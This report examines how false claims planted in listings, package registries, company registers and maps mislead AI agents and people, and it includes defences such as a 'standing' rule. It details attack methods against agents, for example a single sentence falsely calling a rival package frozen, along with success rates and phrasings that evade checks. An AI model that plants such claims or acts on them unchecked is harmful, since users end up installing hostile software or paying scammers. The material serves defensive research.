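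A false fact can also sway an agent's choice without an instruction. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested this on shopping agents. In a typical case, the listing claimed that the cheaper of two suitable products had been discontinued and that a more expensive one was its successor. Across 90 scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite recommended the more expensive product 73.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 tended to treat the claim as something to verify, for example by checking availability with the merchant.

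The researchers also tested Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the false sentence into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When it fetched a web page containing the same sentence, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials, compared with none of 12 for a page without the sentence. The assistant's protection apparently covered text typed by users but not text on web pages, where a seller's text would be.

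The purchases in the main experiments followed Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses signed records of what the user asked for, what is in the cart and how the user pays. A false claim about stock does not invalidate these records, because the cart contains a real product at its advertised price. Checks that compared the cart with the listing rejected none of 68 carts produced by the attack.

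Louck and colleagues propose that an agent without a budget should ask the user before it picks the more expensive of two suitable products. This rule flagged all 68 carts. It also interrupted all 16 honest requests in which a more expensive product was the right choice and the user had given no budget, but none of the eight with a budget. The rule only works if people read the question before agreeing, and a seller can avoid it by matching the competitor's price.

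### One false sentence in a package description

The same three researchers moved the attack to package registries in a paper of October 2026. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, gave agents two competing package entries and asked them to choose one. The attacker publishes under its own account, changes nothing except its own description, and breaks into nothing. In the paper's main example, with the packages renamed A and B here, the agent saw roughly this:

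| Field | Package A | Package B (the attacker's) |
|---|---|---|
| Last release | 27 August 2026 | 11 June 2025 |
| Weekly downloads | 4,210,000 | 61,000 |
| Marked as deprecated | No | No |
| Description | An ordinary summary | The same summary, plus a claim that B is the maintained successor to A, which is frozen and only receives security fixes |

Every field that distinguishes A from B favours A, but the agent installed B, even though it noted B's older release date. The false sentence works partly by explaining away A's recent releases. They would normally show that somebody maintains A, but the sentence presents them as left over from an abandoned project.

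Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the attacker's package in all 90 trials, and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b did so in 66 of 90. Neither chose it in any of the 180 control trials, which omitted the false sentence.

Models don't always act on the choices they state, so the researchers also had them call an installation tool. They recorded the package name in each call without installing anything. Gpt-oss-120b named the attacker's package in 58 of 72 trials, Claude Opus 5 in 43, and GPT-5.5 in none. In the shopping scenarios, however, Opus 5 resisted and GPT-5.5 often gave in. One possible reason is that the shopping agent could suggest checking with the merchant, whereas the installation task required an immediate tool call. Whatever the reason, a model's resistance in one kind of catalogue is poor evidence of its resistance in another.

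These attack trials used package entries from four programming ecosystems. Amazon listings served mainly to test for false alarms, and a smaller attack trial on them had little success. In that trial, the model had to choose products by star rating. Claims that disputed what the rating meant changed 4 of 59 choices, and claims about a product's condition or origin changed 2 of 59. The same model, gpt-oss-120b, changed its choice in 39 of 75 cases on scenarios from the researchers' earlier shopping study.

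The agent could see the ratings, but no field in the shopping scenarios showed whether a product had been discontinued. A lie therefore seems to work best when the listing contains nothing to check it against. Even a relevant field gives only partial protection. When the researchers told Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to choose the package with the more recent release date, it still chose the package the false sentence favoured in 45 of 72 trials. In one reply, the model quoted both dates correctly and then chose the package with the older date.

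### Why signatures and labels fail

A valid signature made almost no difference. The attack succeeded in 69 of 72 trials when the attacker's package carried one, and in all 72 trials without it. In half of the replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the false claim, although the signature only linked the package to its publisher.

Many defences against hostile text check where the text came from (provenance tracking), how much it influenced the decision, or whether the resulting action serves the user. A poisoned registry entry passes all three checks, even when they work correctly, because the user wanted the agent to search that registry, descriptions are supposed to influence the choice, and the user asked the agent to install a package.

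The easiest remaining measure is to tell the model who wrote the text it is reading. Louck and colleagues tested several versions of this on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and compared them with deleting text. The last column shows how often each measure changed the agent's choice between two honest packages.

| Measure | Attacks that still worked | Honest choices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Present each description as a statement by its publisher | 72 of 72 | 6.2% |
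| Add a warning that nobody has checked claims about other packages | 51 of 72 | 9.3% |
| Mark the suspicious sentence and say it must not decide the choice | 3 of 72 | 2.8% |
| Delete the suspicious sentence | 0 of 72 | 2.6% |
| Delete the whole description | 0 of 72 | 21.0% |

With the simple label, the model would repeat that the claim came from the publisher, then treat it as established. Marking the sentence itself worked much better, but in the attacks that still succeeded, the model could mistake the note for an official registry warning about the honest package, which can give the false claim more authority than it had without the note.

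### Who may speak about what

The alternative in *Standing, Not Truth* is to ask whether a publisher is entitled to make a claim at all. This entitlement is called standing. A publisher has standing to describe its own product, and anyone the platform has put in charge of a certain kind of fact has standing to state such facts about everyone. With s as the speaker, u as the subject of the claim and p as the kind of fact, a claim is admissible if

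**s = u, or s ∈ AUTHORITY(p)**

AUTHORITY(p) is the platform's list of parties that may make claims of kind p. The rule doesn't depend on what the claim asserts, so nobody has to check whether the claim is true.

In the example above, the publisher of package B makes two claims. The first is that B includes health checks for network connections. The software keeps this claim, even if B has no such feature, because the publisher is describing its own package. The second is that A is frozen, which is a claim about another package's maintenance status. The registry has not authorised B's publisher to make such claims, so the software deletes the sentence. If the registry marked A as deprecated, the rule would admit that statement, because deprecation is the registry's decision.

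The rule is a simple lookup, but it needs the marketing prose converted into a speaker, a subject and a claim. The registry already records the speaker. The researchers used a language model, GLM-5.3, to extract the subject and claim, though it can misread a description. This step cost about $0.000035 per decision.

### What the check stops and what it costs

Of 144 attacks, 131 had succeeded against two models. With the check in place and only the offending sentence deleted, 130 of those 131 failed, and none of 348 choices between honest packages changed. In the same comparison, a published defence that measures how much outside text influences a decision stopped seven attacks and changed 24 choices between honest packages.

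The check rarely flags honest entries. When the researchers ran it on 645 pairs of them from npm and Amazon, it flagged six, or 0.9%. Five were on npm, of which three did make a claim about another package and two were errors in matching names. When the researchers repeated part of the screening with a second language model, it flagged a similar share of entries but mostly different ones. Only two of the eight pairs flagged by at least one model were flagged by both. Whether an honest publisher loses a sentence could therefore depend on which model runs the check.

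Removing suspicious sentences can also delete legitimate text. In a run that did this without first applying the rule, the affected honest publishers kept only 28% to 42% of their descriptions. About half of the deletions that the researchers inspected had removed a publisher's statements about its own package.

To test whether an attacker could evade the check, the researchers gave a language model full details of how the check worked and asked for new phrasings. Of 30 templates, 27 got past the check every time. But 29 of the templates, when tried on gpt-oss-120b, changed only 6 of 348 decisions (1.7%). The phrasings that got through were mostly too vague to be persuasive, such as a joke hinting at an enormous number of downloads.

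Three simpler tricks also failed. Attributing the lie to an unnamed third party preserved most of its effect, but the check flagged it every time. The check also flagged the lie every time the attacker split it over two sentences. Phrasing the lie as a question occasionally got it past the check, but it then changed no decisions. Together, the tests covered a few dozen phrasings, and a more persistent attacker may find a better one.

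Results were less clear on 13 other models. The attack succeeded in 50.7% of 840 trials, and 10.3% of those successes persisted after the false sentence was deleted. Some of the remaining successes did not depend on the false claim. One model repeatedly mistook the earlier of two dates for the later one, and it still picked the attacker's package after the package's entire description was removed.

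### What the rule cannot catch

The rule does not stop two published kinds of attack. In the first, the attacker makes claims about its own product. ToolHijacker, for example, optimises a description until agents prefer the attacker's tool. The rule allows this because the attacker is describing its own tool, and it would allow the exaggerations in the Toolflation experiment for the same reason. In the second, the attacker adds a criterion for the choice, for instance by writing that serious projects should only use libraries with a certain feature. That sentence names no rival, so there is no subject to check.

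Platforms would need other measures against false claims and planted standards. Published test results can expose a false claim someone makes about their own tool. A planted standard is harder to counter, because advice on how to choose a library can be sound and still favour the person who gives it.

### Honest comparisons

Nestaas and colleagues left open "where one should set the boundary between black-hat and benign SEO for LLMs" (SEO, or search engine optimisation, means writing pages so that they rank well). Standing draws a boundary that software can apply, but the rule doesn't check whether a claim is true, so it deletes true comparisons along with false ones. One of the npm packages it flagged, neo-async, describes itself as a faster drop-in replacement for async. If that is correct, a developer looking for a replacement would want to read it.

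The loss was small in the researchers' sample, where none of the five flagged npm descriptions had affected the agent's choice. It might grow as sellers learn that agents respond to comparisons. The rule also favours established products. Suppose a developer abandons a popular library and somebody else publishes a maintained copy. The rule bars the new publisher from saying that the original is abandoned, and Louck and colleagues would leave it to the original's owner to name a successor. If that owner has disappeared, the agent would have to infer from the original's last release date that it was abandoned.

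The rule removes a developer's warning that another package contains a dangerous flaw. The proposed remedy is for registries to add recognised security teams to the list of parties that may make such claims. Registries that omit this step would suppress genuine warnings, but adding it still requires deciding who counts as recognised and who settles disputes.

Consumer law may not settle the matter soon. US regulators have published guidance on endorsements and search advertising, but it may not cover text written for agents. *Advertising to Agents* (2026), which measures how tool descriptions influence models, leaves that question open.

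Registries could keep some honest comparisons by checking them against bound fields, and the researchers tested part of this with release dates. When a sentence gave a limit, such as no release after a certain date, the software caught all 40 false claims and wrongly flagged one of 40 true ones. When a sentence gave a specific date, it caught 25 of 40 and wrongly flagged 21, largely because it read the name of a month as an exact day. Better date handling might fix that, but 48 of the 72 attack sentences made claims that didn't refer to any field in the entry, such as "retired from active development", which a registry can't confirm or refute from its own records.

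## Company registers

Companies supply most of the information in a company register, though the register seems more trustworthy than a package index or a shop because a government runs it. For a long time, the UK's registrar published companies' filings with few checks. People have used the UK register to make empty companies look rich, and have filed false statements about well-known ones.

### What the registrar certifies

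Companies House, which runs the UK register, certifies that a company exists as a legal person. It also assigns the company number and sets the date of incorporation, so these are bound fields. The rest of an entry begins as a statement by the applicant or the company:

| Part of the entry | Who supplies it | What Companies House checks |
|---|---|---|
| Number and incorporation date | Companies House | Nothing to check |
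| Name | The applicant | Existing names and a set of restrictions |
| Directors and owners | The applicant | Identity, since November 2025 |
| Registered office | The applicant | May remove a misused address later |
| Line of business | The applicant, from a list of codes | No permission needed, even for "bank" |
| Accounts | The company | Some screening, but accuracy is the company's responsibility |

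By law, the registrar must promote the accuracy of the register and try to keep its records from giving the public "a false or misleading impression". These goals do not guarantee that the register is accurate, and Companies House's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) calls cleaning existing data "a multi-year endeavour".

### Who relies on the register

Before accepting a business customer, a bank has to establish that the company exists, find out who owns and controls it, and screen those people. It then has to keep checking for changes. Suppliers look at the same records when deciding whether to give credit. *The Know-Your-Business Business* (Birch, 2026) cites an estimate that financial firms spent about $20 billion on systems for customer checks in 2025. Birch believes most of this money goes on reassembling the same evidence from the same registers and data resellers.

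Software probably makes most of the lookups on company registers. The UK register had 5.48 million companies at the end of March 2026 and received 14.6 billion lookups over the previous year, or about 2,700 per company. The total was down from 16.3 billion the year before, so there is no sign of a surge in traffic from AI agents.

There is little evidence that agents do these checks. PYMNTS's *Incore Bank's AI Hits 99% Accuracy on KYC Checks* (2026) reports that the bank tested agents on background checks of customers, known as "know your customer" (KYC) checks. The 99% measures how accurately the system extracted data from customers' documents, not whether the data was true. *Reasoning agents enter the onboarding process for banks* (2026), an opinion piece by three IBM researchers, Patil, Bid and Basu, describes agents as the next phase of such checks, but IBM sells technology of this kind.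 Companexia, a website that republishes Companies House data, advertises an AI that will read a company's filings and answer questions about them, but marks it "coming soon". There seem to be no public figures on how many business checks agents carry out, or how many end without a person reviewing the result.

### From application to public record

An online application to form a company now goes through roughly these steps:

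1. Each director proves their identity through the government's One Login service, at a Post Office or through an authorised service provider, and receives a personal code.
2. The applicant submits the name, address, directors, owners and line of business, and pays the fee.
3. Companies House checks the name and the directors' verification, and screens the application for signs of fraud.
4. If it finds no problem, it incorporates the company and publishes the entry.
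5. The people who control the company have another 14 days to verify their own identities, so a new entry can name an owner whom nobody has checked yet.

Companies House has charged £100 for a digital application since 1 February 2026, or £156 for same-day service. The fee was £12 until May 2024 and then £50, according to SME Web's *Companies House to double incorporation fee from £50 to £100*. The increase matters most to people who register companies in bulk. Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026) describes three linked firms that helped overseas clients register more than 11,000 UK companies without any money-laundering checks. Registering 11,000 companies would cost £132,000 at £12 each and £1.1 million at £100 each. The increase hardly matters to someone who needs a single convincing company to obtain a £50,000 loan.

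A new company name can't be the same as an existing one or too similar to it, and some words require permission. Since March 2024, Companies House can also refuse a name if it has reason to believe that the applicant intends to use the name for fraud, or that the name contains computer code or falsely suggests a link to a foreign government or an international organisation (*Our new powers to challenge and change company names*, 2024).

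In the year to March 2026, Companies House stopped 9,556 applications for new companies as suspicious, up from 2,302 the year before. The 9,556 were about 1.2% of the applications it stopped or accepted. It also stopped 17,241 filings for existing companies. Nobody knows how many false submissions got through, and some of the rejected applicants may have succeeded later. Gateley's *The role and powers of the registrar* explains that the registrar gives a reason when it rejects a filing and that the company can resubmit it.

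### What an identity check adds

"Donald Duck" and "Jesus Christ" have both been listed as active directors on the Companies House register, according to City A.M.'s *Hundreds of ‘erroneous’ Companies House filings reveal widespread misinformation on big firms*. The identity check should end such entries. It also makes it harder to name a real person as a director without their knowledge, which is much more harmful.

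By 11 November 2026, 88.1% of companies had met the identity verification requirements (Salvador, 2026, *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*). If the register was still about the same size as in March, roughly 650,000 companies had not. Each director's verification status is public, so an agent can look it up. Companies House says it will add notes to the records of companies that have missed the legal deadline, but gives no date (*Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy*, 2026).

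A verified director is a real person but may not run the company. In March 2026 Companies House discovered that criminals had found people in a Northern Irish community through social media, paid them for their personal details, and used those details to set up fraudulent companies. The annual report doesn't state whether any of these people had passed the identity check. The case shows that a real identity can be bought cheaply. The people who sold theirs could face legal trouble if the companies are investigated.

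The check on people who file documents on a company's behalf has not started yet. Mishcon de Reya's *Companies House reform* (2026) notes that some of the remaining reforms have been delayed until 2027.

### Company names that contained code

In 2016 Sam Pizzey registered a company whose name looked like a database command to delete a table called "companies". Pizzey meant it as a joke and deliberately made the command invalid (The Stack, 2022). A second company, registered in 2020, had a working web script tag in its name. Websites that copied the name from Companies House without sanitising it loaded a script from an outside address.

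That script only displayed a harmless alert, but an attacker could have used a hostile one against visitors to any of the affected sites, some of which handled directors' personal data. The founder reported the problem to Companies House and the National Cyber Security Centre, and began contacting the operators of sites that had triggered the script. Companies House had been obliged to display the exact name because its rules did not forbid it. It asked the company to choose another, and the founder settled on "That Company Whose Name Used To Contain HTML Script Tags Ltd". Companies House then deleted the old name from its records, including scanned documents.

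Since March 2024 the *Companies Act 2006* has barred any name that, in the opinion of the Secretary of State, "consists of or includes computer ...". The Act does not define "computer code". A related section, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Registrar's power to change names containing computer code*, lets the registrar rename an existing company and remove every reference to the old name. Willison, in *[NAME AVAILABLE ON REQUEST FROM COMPANIES HOUSE]*, noticed that the register now shows the words of that title in place of Pizzey's joke name.

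There appears to be no confirmed case of a company name or filing that contains instructions for an AI model. An instruction in plain English might not count as computer code, although Companies House could still reject it as a name intended for fraud. Pizzey suggested to The Stack that the next project might be to ask "how normal can I make a malicious company name look?" Websites have standard ways to make a script tag harmless, but a language model has no equally reliable way to separate a name from its instructions. Accounts would be a better hiding place than names because they can contain many pages of prose, and no one seems to have published a search of them for such instructions.

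### Banks with invented balance sheets

A company needs approval from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, to use the word "bank" in its name, but anyone can choose "bank" or even "central bank" as a company's line of business. Tax Policy Associates' *How criminals are setting up fake banks on Companies House* (2025) describes a simple program that searched for companies that had exploited this gap. The program looked for self-described banks that the FCA did not regulate and that claimed at least £10 million in cash or another balance sheet item above £100 million, and it found 16 in three minutes.

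One company in the article claimed to have £499.5 billion in cash, about three times the value of the drug company AstraZeneca. Another had reported the same £30 million every year since 2011, with no interest and no expenses. Not every company was fake. One belonged to the P&O group and had probably picked the wrong code by mistake, another looked like an abandoned start-up, and a third denied fraud but couldn't explain its figures.

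The accounts of 1 Stallion Ltd show that a professional appearance proves little. They reported a turnover of £12.5 billion and an audit fee of £888 million. They also named an auditor and an audit firm, but neither had ever seen the accounts. An auditor's name in accounts on the register can be free text, where the filer can type any name, so checking it means asking the auditor.

Investors, lenders and trading partners are the obvious targets. Tax Policy Associates says it has evidence that some of the companies had laundered money, deceived investors or lent credibility to frauds. It also spoke to someone who had declined a business proposal from a company linked to 1 Stallion. The FCA may also have missed the signs, since it registered a connected firm to provide payment services even though one of that firm's directors was a company with obviously false accounts.

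Five other companies went beyond giving a false line of business and filed false accounts. One claimed a turnover of £642 million, and another reported that its assets had grown from £629,000 to £84 million in one year, according to Companies House's *Collaborating with the Insolvency Service to tackle economic crime* (2025). They also used the names of real accountancy firms without permission. The High Court shut down all five in July 2025. The Insolvency Service's *Five companies shut down for filing false and forged accounts* notes that the accounts were in poor English and contained no evidence of real trading.

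A careful reader would catch most of these forgeries. A dormant company shouldn't have £100 million that never earns interest, and a bank should appear in the FCA's records. An agent could check both, and the second check uses a source that the company doesn't control. But an agent that only has to report a company's turnover or cash balance will find a clear figure in an official register. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents accept such figures.

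The search program reads only accounts that companies file electronically, and as many as a third of companies send theirs by post. A fraudster who knows this could avoid the program by filing on paper.

### Companies that borrow a name

In November 2025, accountancy practices began to find new companies with names very like their own. *Duplicate firms appearing on Companies House* (2025), published by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports that each company had one director, was incorporated on 10 or 11 November, and used an existing firm's trading name with a city name or a word such as "audit" or "tax" added. Identity checks for new directors became mandatory on 18 November, so whoever was behind the companies may have been trying to beat the deadline.

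The motive was unclear when ICAEW published its warning. Clients looking for the real firm could have contacted the copy instead or paid its invoices. The rule against similar names evidently didn't stop these registrations, perhaps because a firm can trade under a name it has never registered as a company. An agent that searched for the firm by name might have found the clone, which had a valid company number. The incorporation date would have been the best clue, since an established practice is unlikely to be a few days old.

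Fraudsters also cloned restaurant companies in 2024. Companies House's *Then and now* (2025) reports that the registry removed 965 of these clones and 2,895 fraudulent appointments. That is exactly three appointments per company, which suggests that somebody used a template to register them.

### Filings by people with no right to make them

In February 2024, somebody used a single account to file about 800 forms on 190 real companies, changing what the register showed about them. City A.M. reports that the forms declared the companies' secured debts settled. When a company borrows against its property, the lender registers a charge, a legal claim on that property if the borrower doesn't pay. The forms made it look as if the lenders had given up their claims. Fourteen of the forms concerned charges on the supermarket chain Sainsbury's, including one from 1969.

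The false forms did not legally cancel any charges, but a new lender might have believed them, lent against the same property and later discovered that another bank had the first claim. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, sent its members an urgent warning. Companies House blocked the account and promised to remove the forms, but they were still visible when City A.M. reported on them in March, more than a month after the first appeared. Nobody had established the motive.

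The forms stated that "a person with an interest in the registration of the charge" had authorised them. The registry accepted this claim to standing without checking whether the sender had any connection with the debt.

A more serious failure came to light in March 2026. John Hewitt, who works for a company services provider, discovered that a user of Companies House's online filing service could get into any other company's private account. The user logged in normally, chose to file for another company, and entered its number. A prompt for that company's authentication code then appeared, but pressing the browser's "back" button a few times opened the account without it. *Companies House flaw exposed five million directors and enabled company hijacking* (Neidle, 2026) describes how Hewitt demonstrated the flaw with the permission of two company owners. Companies House closed the service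 soon after Neidle reported the flaw, and has since fixed it.

The flaw revealed directors' home addresses, full dates of birth and company email addresses. It also allowed a stranger to file new accounts or change a company's directors, but not to alter documents already on file. During the demonstration, the service sent its confirmation email to Hewitt rather than to the company whose record was being changed, so a real victim might not have noticed. Neidle's test change never appeared on the register, but Companies House later confirmed that unauthorised filings had been possible.

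Directors risked identity theft, and banks risked lending to impostors. Security experts told Neidle that a careful gang might take over about 20 small companies a week, borrow £50,000 in the name of each, and go unnoticed for some time. A bank's agent would have seen the right company number, a long history and a newly appointed director, all on the official website. The gang would have needed a login, which anyone could get by forming a company for £100.

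The flaw existed from 11 October 2025 to 13 March 2026. Companies House's *WebFiling issue* (2026) reports "a very small number" of unauthorised accesses or attempted changes, which the agency believes are linked. The annual report rates the overall impact as very low and says the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, has closed the case. Neidle had first argued that somebody must have found the flaw by accident during those five months. The investigation suggests that hardly anyone exploited it, though this was mostly luck.

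### Powers to query, reject and remove

Until March 2024, a false entry could stay on the Companies House register for a long time, and removing it often required a lengthy legal process. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave the registrar the power to question a filing before or after publication. The registrar can refuse a filing before it is published. After publication, the registrar can send the company a formal query and, depending on whether and how the company responds, correct the record, add a note, prosecute or strike the company off. According to Companies House's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*, it can now remove more kinds of false information without a court order.

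The table compares first-year figures from Rocca, in *Companies House claims new powers are yielding real world impact*, with the latest ones from Companies House:

| Removed, redacted or challenged | March 2024 to March 2025 | Figure published for March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered office addresses | 82,600 | 151,000 |
| Officers' addresses | 66,900 | 119,000 |
| Addresses of people with control | 55,100 | 95,200 |
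| Incorporation documents | 49,800 | 77,900 |
| Other documents | 11,200 | 22,900 |

The annual report presents the later removal figures as one year's work, but Credit Connect's *Report highlights Companies House register reform profgress* (2026) gives the 151,000 office addresses as a total since March 2024. The other figures may also be running totals, so the two columns do not show that removals nearly doubled. The number of companies on which Companies House used its new powers is clearer. It rose from 100,400 in the first year to 157,679 in the year to March 2026.

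Misused addresses are the most common problem because criminals often register companies at the homes of people who know nothing about them. Victims can end up with damaged credit ratings and demands to pay the companies' debts. Companies House replaces a misused office address with its own and strikes the company off if the company fails to provide a proper one. Tax Policy Associates found that one of the companies it suspected of being fake banks had twice put the old address back.

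Warning notes would help agents more than deletions, because a note shows that something is wrong. But by March 2026, Companies House had added notes to only 1,060 companies, or about one in 5,200, so the absence of a note is little evidence that a record is accurate. Removing a company is also rare. In the same year, 920 companies entered a fast-track process for striking off companies registered on a false basis.

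Companies House also gained access to the National Fraud Database in September 2026 (Liang, 2026, *Companies House gains access to UK's National Fraud Database*). That may help it catch known fraudsters earlier. In a February 2026 survey, 86% of businesses agreed that the reforms would make its data easier to trust. The National Audit Office's *Reforms to Companies House* sets out to examine whether the data have actually become more accurate.

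### Foreign owners of British property

Companies House also runs the Register of Overseas Entities, where foreign companies that own land or buildings in the UK must name the people who own or control them. It had 33,140 entries in March 2026. A company that doesn't register can't easily sell, lease or borrow against its property, so companies have a much stronger reason to comply than they do with most registers.

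A true entry in the register can become false without anyone lying, and identity checks cannot prevent this. For example, a foreign company may close down in its home country while its UK entry still makes it look active. Since June 2025, Companies House has been able to add a note when it reasonably believes this has happened, and by March 2026 it had done so for 339 companies, about 1% of the entries. It has to consult foreign registers to find out, so the accuracy of its own register depends partly on how accurate those are.

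Fines are a weaker tool. Companies House issued 445 penalty notices, worth £23 million, for failure to register, but reversed, waived or wrote off 144 of them. An agent checking a foreign owner should therefore consult the company's home register as well as the UK one.

### Copies that outlive a correction

The Stack notes that dozens of websites and databases copy Companies House data. A correction at the source doesn't automatically reach them. If a reseller updates its copy every 30 days, a false record that Companies House removes after five days can remain in the copy for up to another 30. If the reseller only adds new records and never deletes old ones, the false record can remain indefinitely. T in the yardstick therefore depends on the copy that the agent reads, not on how quickly the registrar acts.

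There seem to be no measurements of how long removed records last in such copies, but they can persist. Companies House scrubbed the 2020 company name containing code from its files, yet The Stack's article still prints it in full. The age of a copy can also be hard to judge. One company's page on Companexia gives its last update as 3 December 2025 but lists changes from March 2026, so an agent reading it couldn't tell which fields were current.

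Copies can also make a false claim look independently confirmed. A bank's agent might find the same invented turnover figure on the official register, on a reseller's website and in a credit report, although all three come from the company's own filing.

The Legal Entity Identifier is a global code that links a company to data about its name, address and owners. About three million exist, and Birch describes the code as the closest thing to a universal business identifier. One of the suspected fake banks also obtained one in 2020, after reporting that its founder had paid €72 million for her shares. The code may correctly identify the company, but it doesn't confirm that the money exists. It also doesn't prove that whoever quotes it represents the company, a gap that digital company credentials are meant to close.

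## Address, map and domain registration records

An agent arranging a delivery or a phone call will usually look up the details on a map, in a business listing or in domain registration records. Scammers have misled AI assistants in everyday use with false phone numbers, although in the known cases they planted the numbers on web pages and review sites, not in an official register. False map labels and a fake domain records server have misled people and ordinary software, but their effect on agents is still conjecture.

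### Official address registers

In most countries, local authorities name streets and number houses, and an official address register records what they decide. Members of the public can't add entries themselves, so an attacker would have to deceive an official or break into the authority's computers. There seems to be no published case of anyone doing either to mislead an AI agent.

An address register confirms that a place exists, but not who lives or works there. Criminals who register companies at strangers' homes use genuine addresses, so an agent that looked one up in the official register would find nothing wrong.

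Official addresses often reach users mixed with other data. Mapbox, which supplies maps to other companies, draws on more than 130 datasets, according to Gundersen's *Zero tolerance for hate speech*. Some come from local governments, and others from open projects that almost anyone can edit. Users usually can't tell from the finished map which labels came from a city government and which from an anonymous volunteer.

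### How an edit to OpenStreetMap goes live

OpenStreetMap is a free world map that volunteers write and correct. An edit goes through these steps:

1. A volunteer opens an account, changes something on the map and uploads the edits as a group, called a changeset.
2. The database publishes the changeset immediately. No one approves it first.
3. Other volunteers look through recent changes, often with OSMCha, a web tool that helps them find suspicious ones.
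4. Anyone who finds a bad edit can reverse it. If the edit is clearly malicious, the OpenStreetMap Wiki advises reversing it first and questioning the contributor in parallel.
5. The Data Working Group, a small team of volunteers, handles cases that the community can't settle and can block accounts.

OpenStreetMap's *OSM condemns recent anti-semitic vandalism* (2018) calls this "soft security" and argues that it works because honest editors vastly outnumber dishonest ones. The Data Working Group is small for a map of the whole world, with 13 active members in the third quarter of 2022. It received 579 new tickets that quarter, including copyright complaints and ordinary disputes. The median time to a first reply was six hours, according to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *DWG Activity Report Q3 2022*.

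OpenStreetMap now also limits how fast an account can edit, a measure it introduced after mappers in Israel reported vandalism in October 2023. HeiGIT's *Analyzing the Changesets of OSM Newcomers* estimated that a limit of 1,000 edits a day could have affected at most 5,095 of 132,423 new users, or about 4%. In the same period, OpenStreetMap blocked 895 users for confirmed vandalism, who had uploaded 63,285 changesets, an average of 71 each. A speed limit reduces damage on that scale but does not stop someone from changing a single phone number.

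Known vandals often want people to notice their edits. In August 2026, somebody added invented surveillance cameras to the map and arranged them to spell offensive words. Ramm announced a ten-year block on the account in *DeFlockerBlocker2026 blocked by woodpeck*. The fake cameras would have been much harder to notice if they had been scattered over plausible street corners. The speed at which volunteers remove obscenities is therefore a poor guide to how long an inconspicuous false entry would survive.

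### How vandalism reached commercial maps in 2018

On 10 August 2018 an OpenStreetMap user gave New York City an antisemitic name and relabelled several landmarks, according to The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018). Volunteers corrected the map within two hours and blocked the user, but the edits had already entered Mapbox's review queue.

Mapbox checked every change with software and then had at least one person approve it. On an average day it reviewed 70,000 changes and blocked about 50 acts of vandalism. The software flagged the new name because it altered a major map feature. It did not treat the offensive wording as an extra risk, because part of that wording is common in legitimate labels. On 16 August a reviewer approved the change by mistake.

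The name appeared on Mapbox's public map on 30 August, and users of Snapchat, Foursquare and New York's Citi Bike scheme saw it. Gundersen reports that it was live for four hours and that Mapbox fixed it 57 minutes after a customer complained. Some phones may have shown it for longer because they had stored the map.

Mapbox published an error that its source, OpenStreetMap, had corrected 20 days earlier. Checking the label against the live OpenStreetMap database just before publication would probably have prevented this.

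Facebook also reviews OpenStreetMap changes before adding them to its own copy. Facebook's *MaRS* explains that the main database receives up to five million changes a day, so software has to share the work with human reviewers. Review can keep vandalism out of a copy, but it also delays corrections. Most of the changes reviewers see are not malicious. *Can we validate every change on OSM*, a Mapbox talk at State of the Map 2018, estimated that 30% of new contributors make a mistake in their first ten edits. Its proposed checks included a search for profanity in 100 languages, which would not detect a false clinic location.

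### What a false map could do to an agent

The 2018 vandalism misled people and ordinary mapping software. No published experiment seems to have planted a false record in a public map and measured how an AI agent responded. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025) comes closest, but it tested false information from roadside transmitters rather than from a publicly editable map. A simulated driving agent received a false message that maintenance work had cut the speed limit from 80 to 40 km/h. In one scenario, the agent lowered its target speed from roughly 90 to 36 km/h, and a separate safety check allowed the change because driving slowly is physically safe.

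In *PINA*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) attacked indoor and outdoor navigation agents with hostile instructions and succeeded 87.5% of the time on average. This is evidence about injected commands rather than false map data. *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* (2026), a review of AI systems that work with geographic data, found no research on how robust these systems are to errors specific to spatial data, and called this the most significant gap it identified.

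### Business listings

Google Maps lists businesses in entries called Business Profiles. A person can create or claim a profile and verify it, typically by entering a code that Google sends to the business's phone, email or postal address, or by filming the premises. Anyone else can suggest changes to the opening hours, phone number or other details.

Verification shows that the claimant controls a phone, a mailbox or a building, but a fraudster can control those too. It also offers no protection once someone steals the owner's account. Google found more than 10,000 fraudulent listings and, in March 2025, sued the people it held responsible. Some were invented listings and others were hijacked accounts of real businesses, according to Android Authority's *Google Maps purges over 10,000 fake business profiles* (2025). The victims were people looking for a service.

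The latest annual figures come from *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026). The earlier figures come from Google's *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy* and an older Google post.

| Year | Fake profiles removed or blocked | Edits blocked or removed | Accounts restricted or disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Over 3 million | Not given | Over 150,000 |
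| 2024 | Over 12 million | Over 70 million | Over 900,000 |
| 2025 | Over 13 million | 79 million | Over 782,000 |

These numbers measure Google's moderation, not how many fakes it missed or how long they stayed up. Google reported that in 2018 it removed more than 90% of the fake profiles before any user could see them, so people may have seen up to 300,000. If the same share held in 2025, that figure would be up to 1.3 million, but Samantaray gives no current share.

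Google now uses its Gemini models to screen suggested changes to place names, for example for political slogans. Such a filter is unlikely to catch a wrong phone number that looks ordinary. In a second measure from April 2026, Google emails verified, active owners about important edits before they go live. This works better against wrong phone numbers because owners will recognise them at once, but it doesn't protect businesses that nobody has claimed.

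### A planted cruise line number

The Washington Post's *Google’s AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) describes the best-documented case of an AI system passing on a planted contact detail. Alex Rivlin needed a shuttle to a cruise ship in Venice and couldn't find Royal Caribbean's phone number in the company's app. He searched Google and called the number highlighted in AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above some search results.

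The person who answered knew what the shuttles cost and where they stopped, and offered to waive the shuttle fees. Rivlin agreed to pay $768 and gave his card details. The charge appeared under an unfamiliar company name, and two more false charges followed the next day. He cancelled the card and got the charges reversed.

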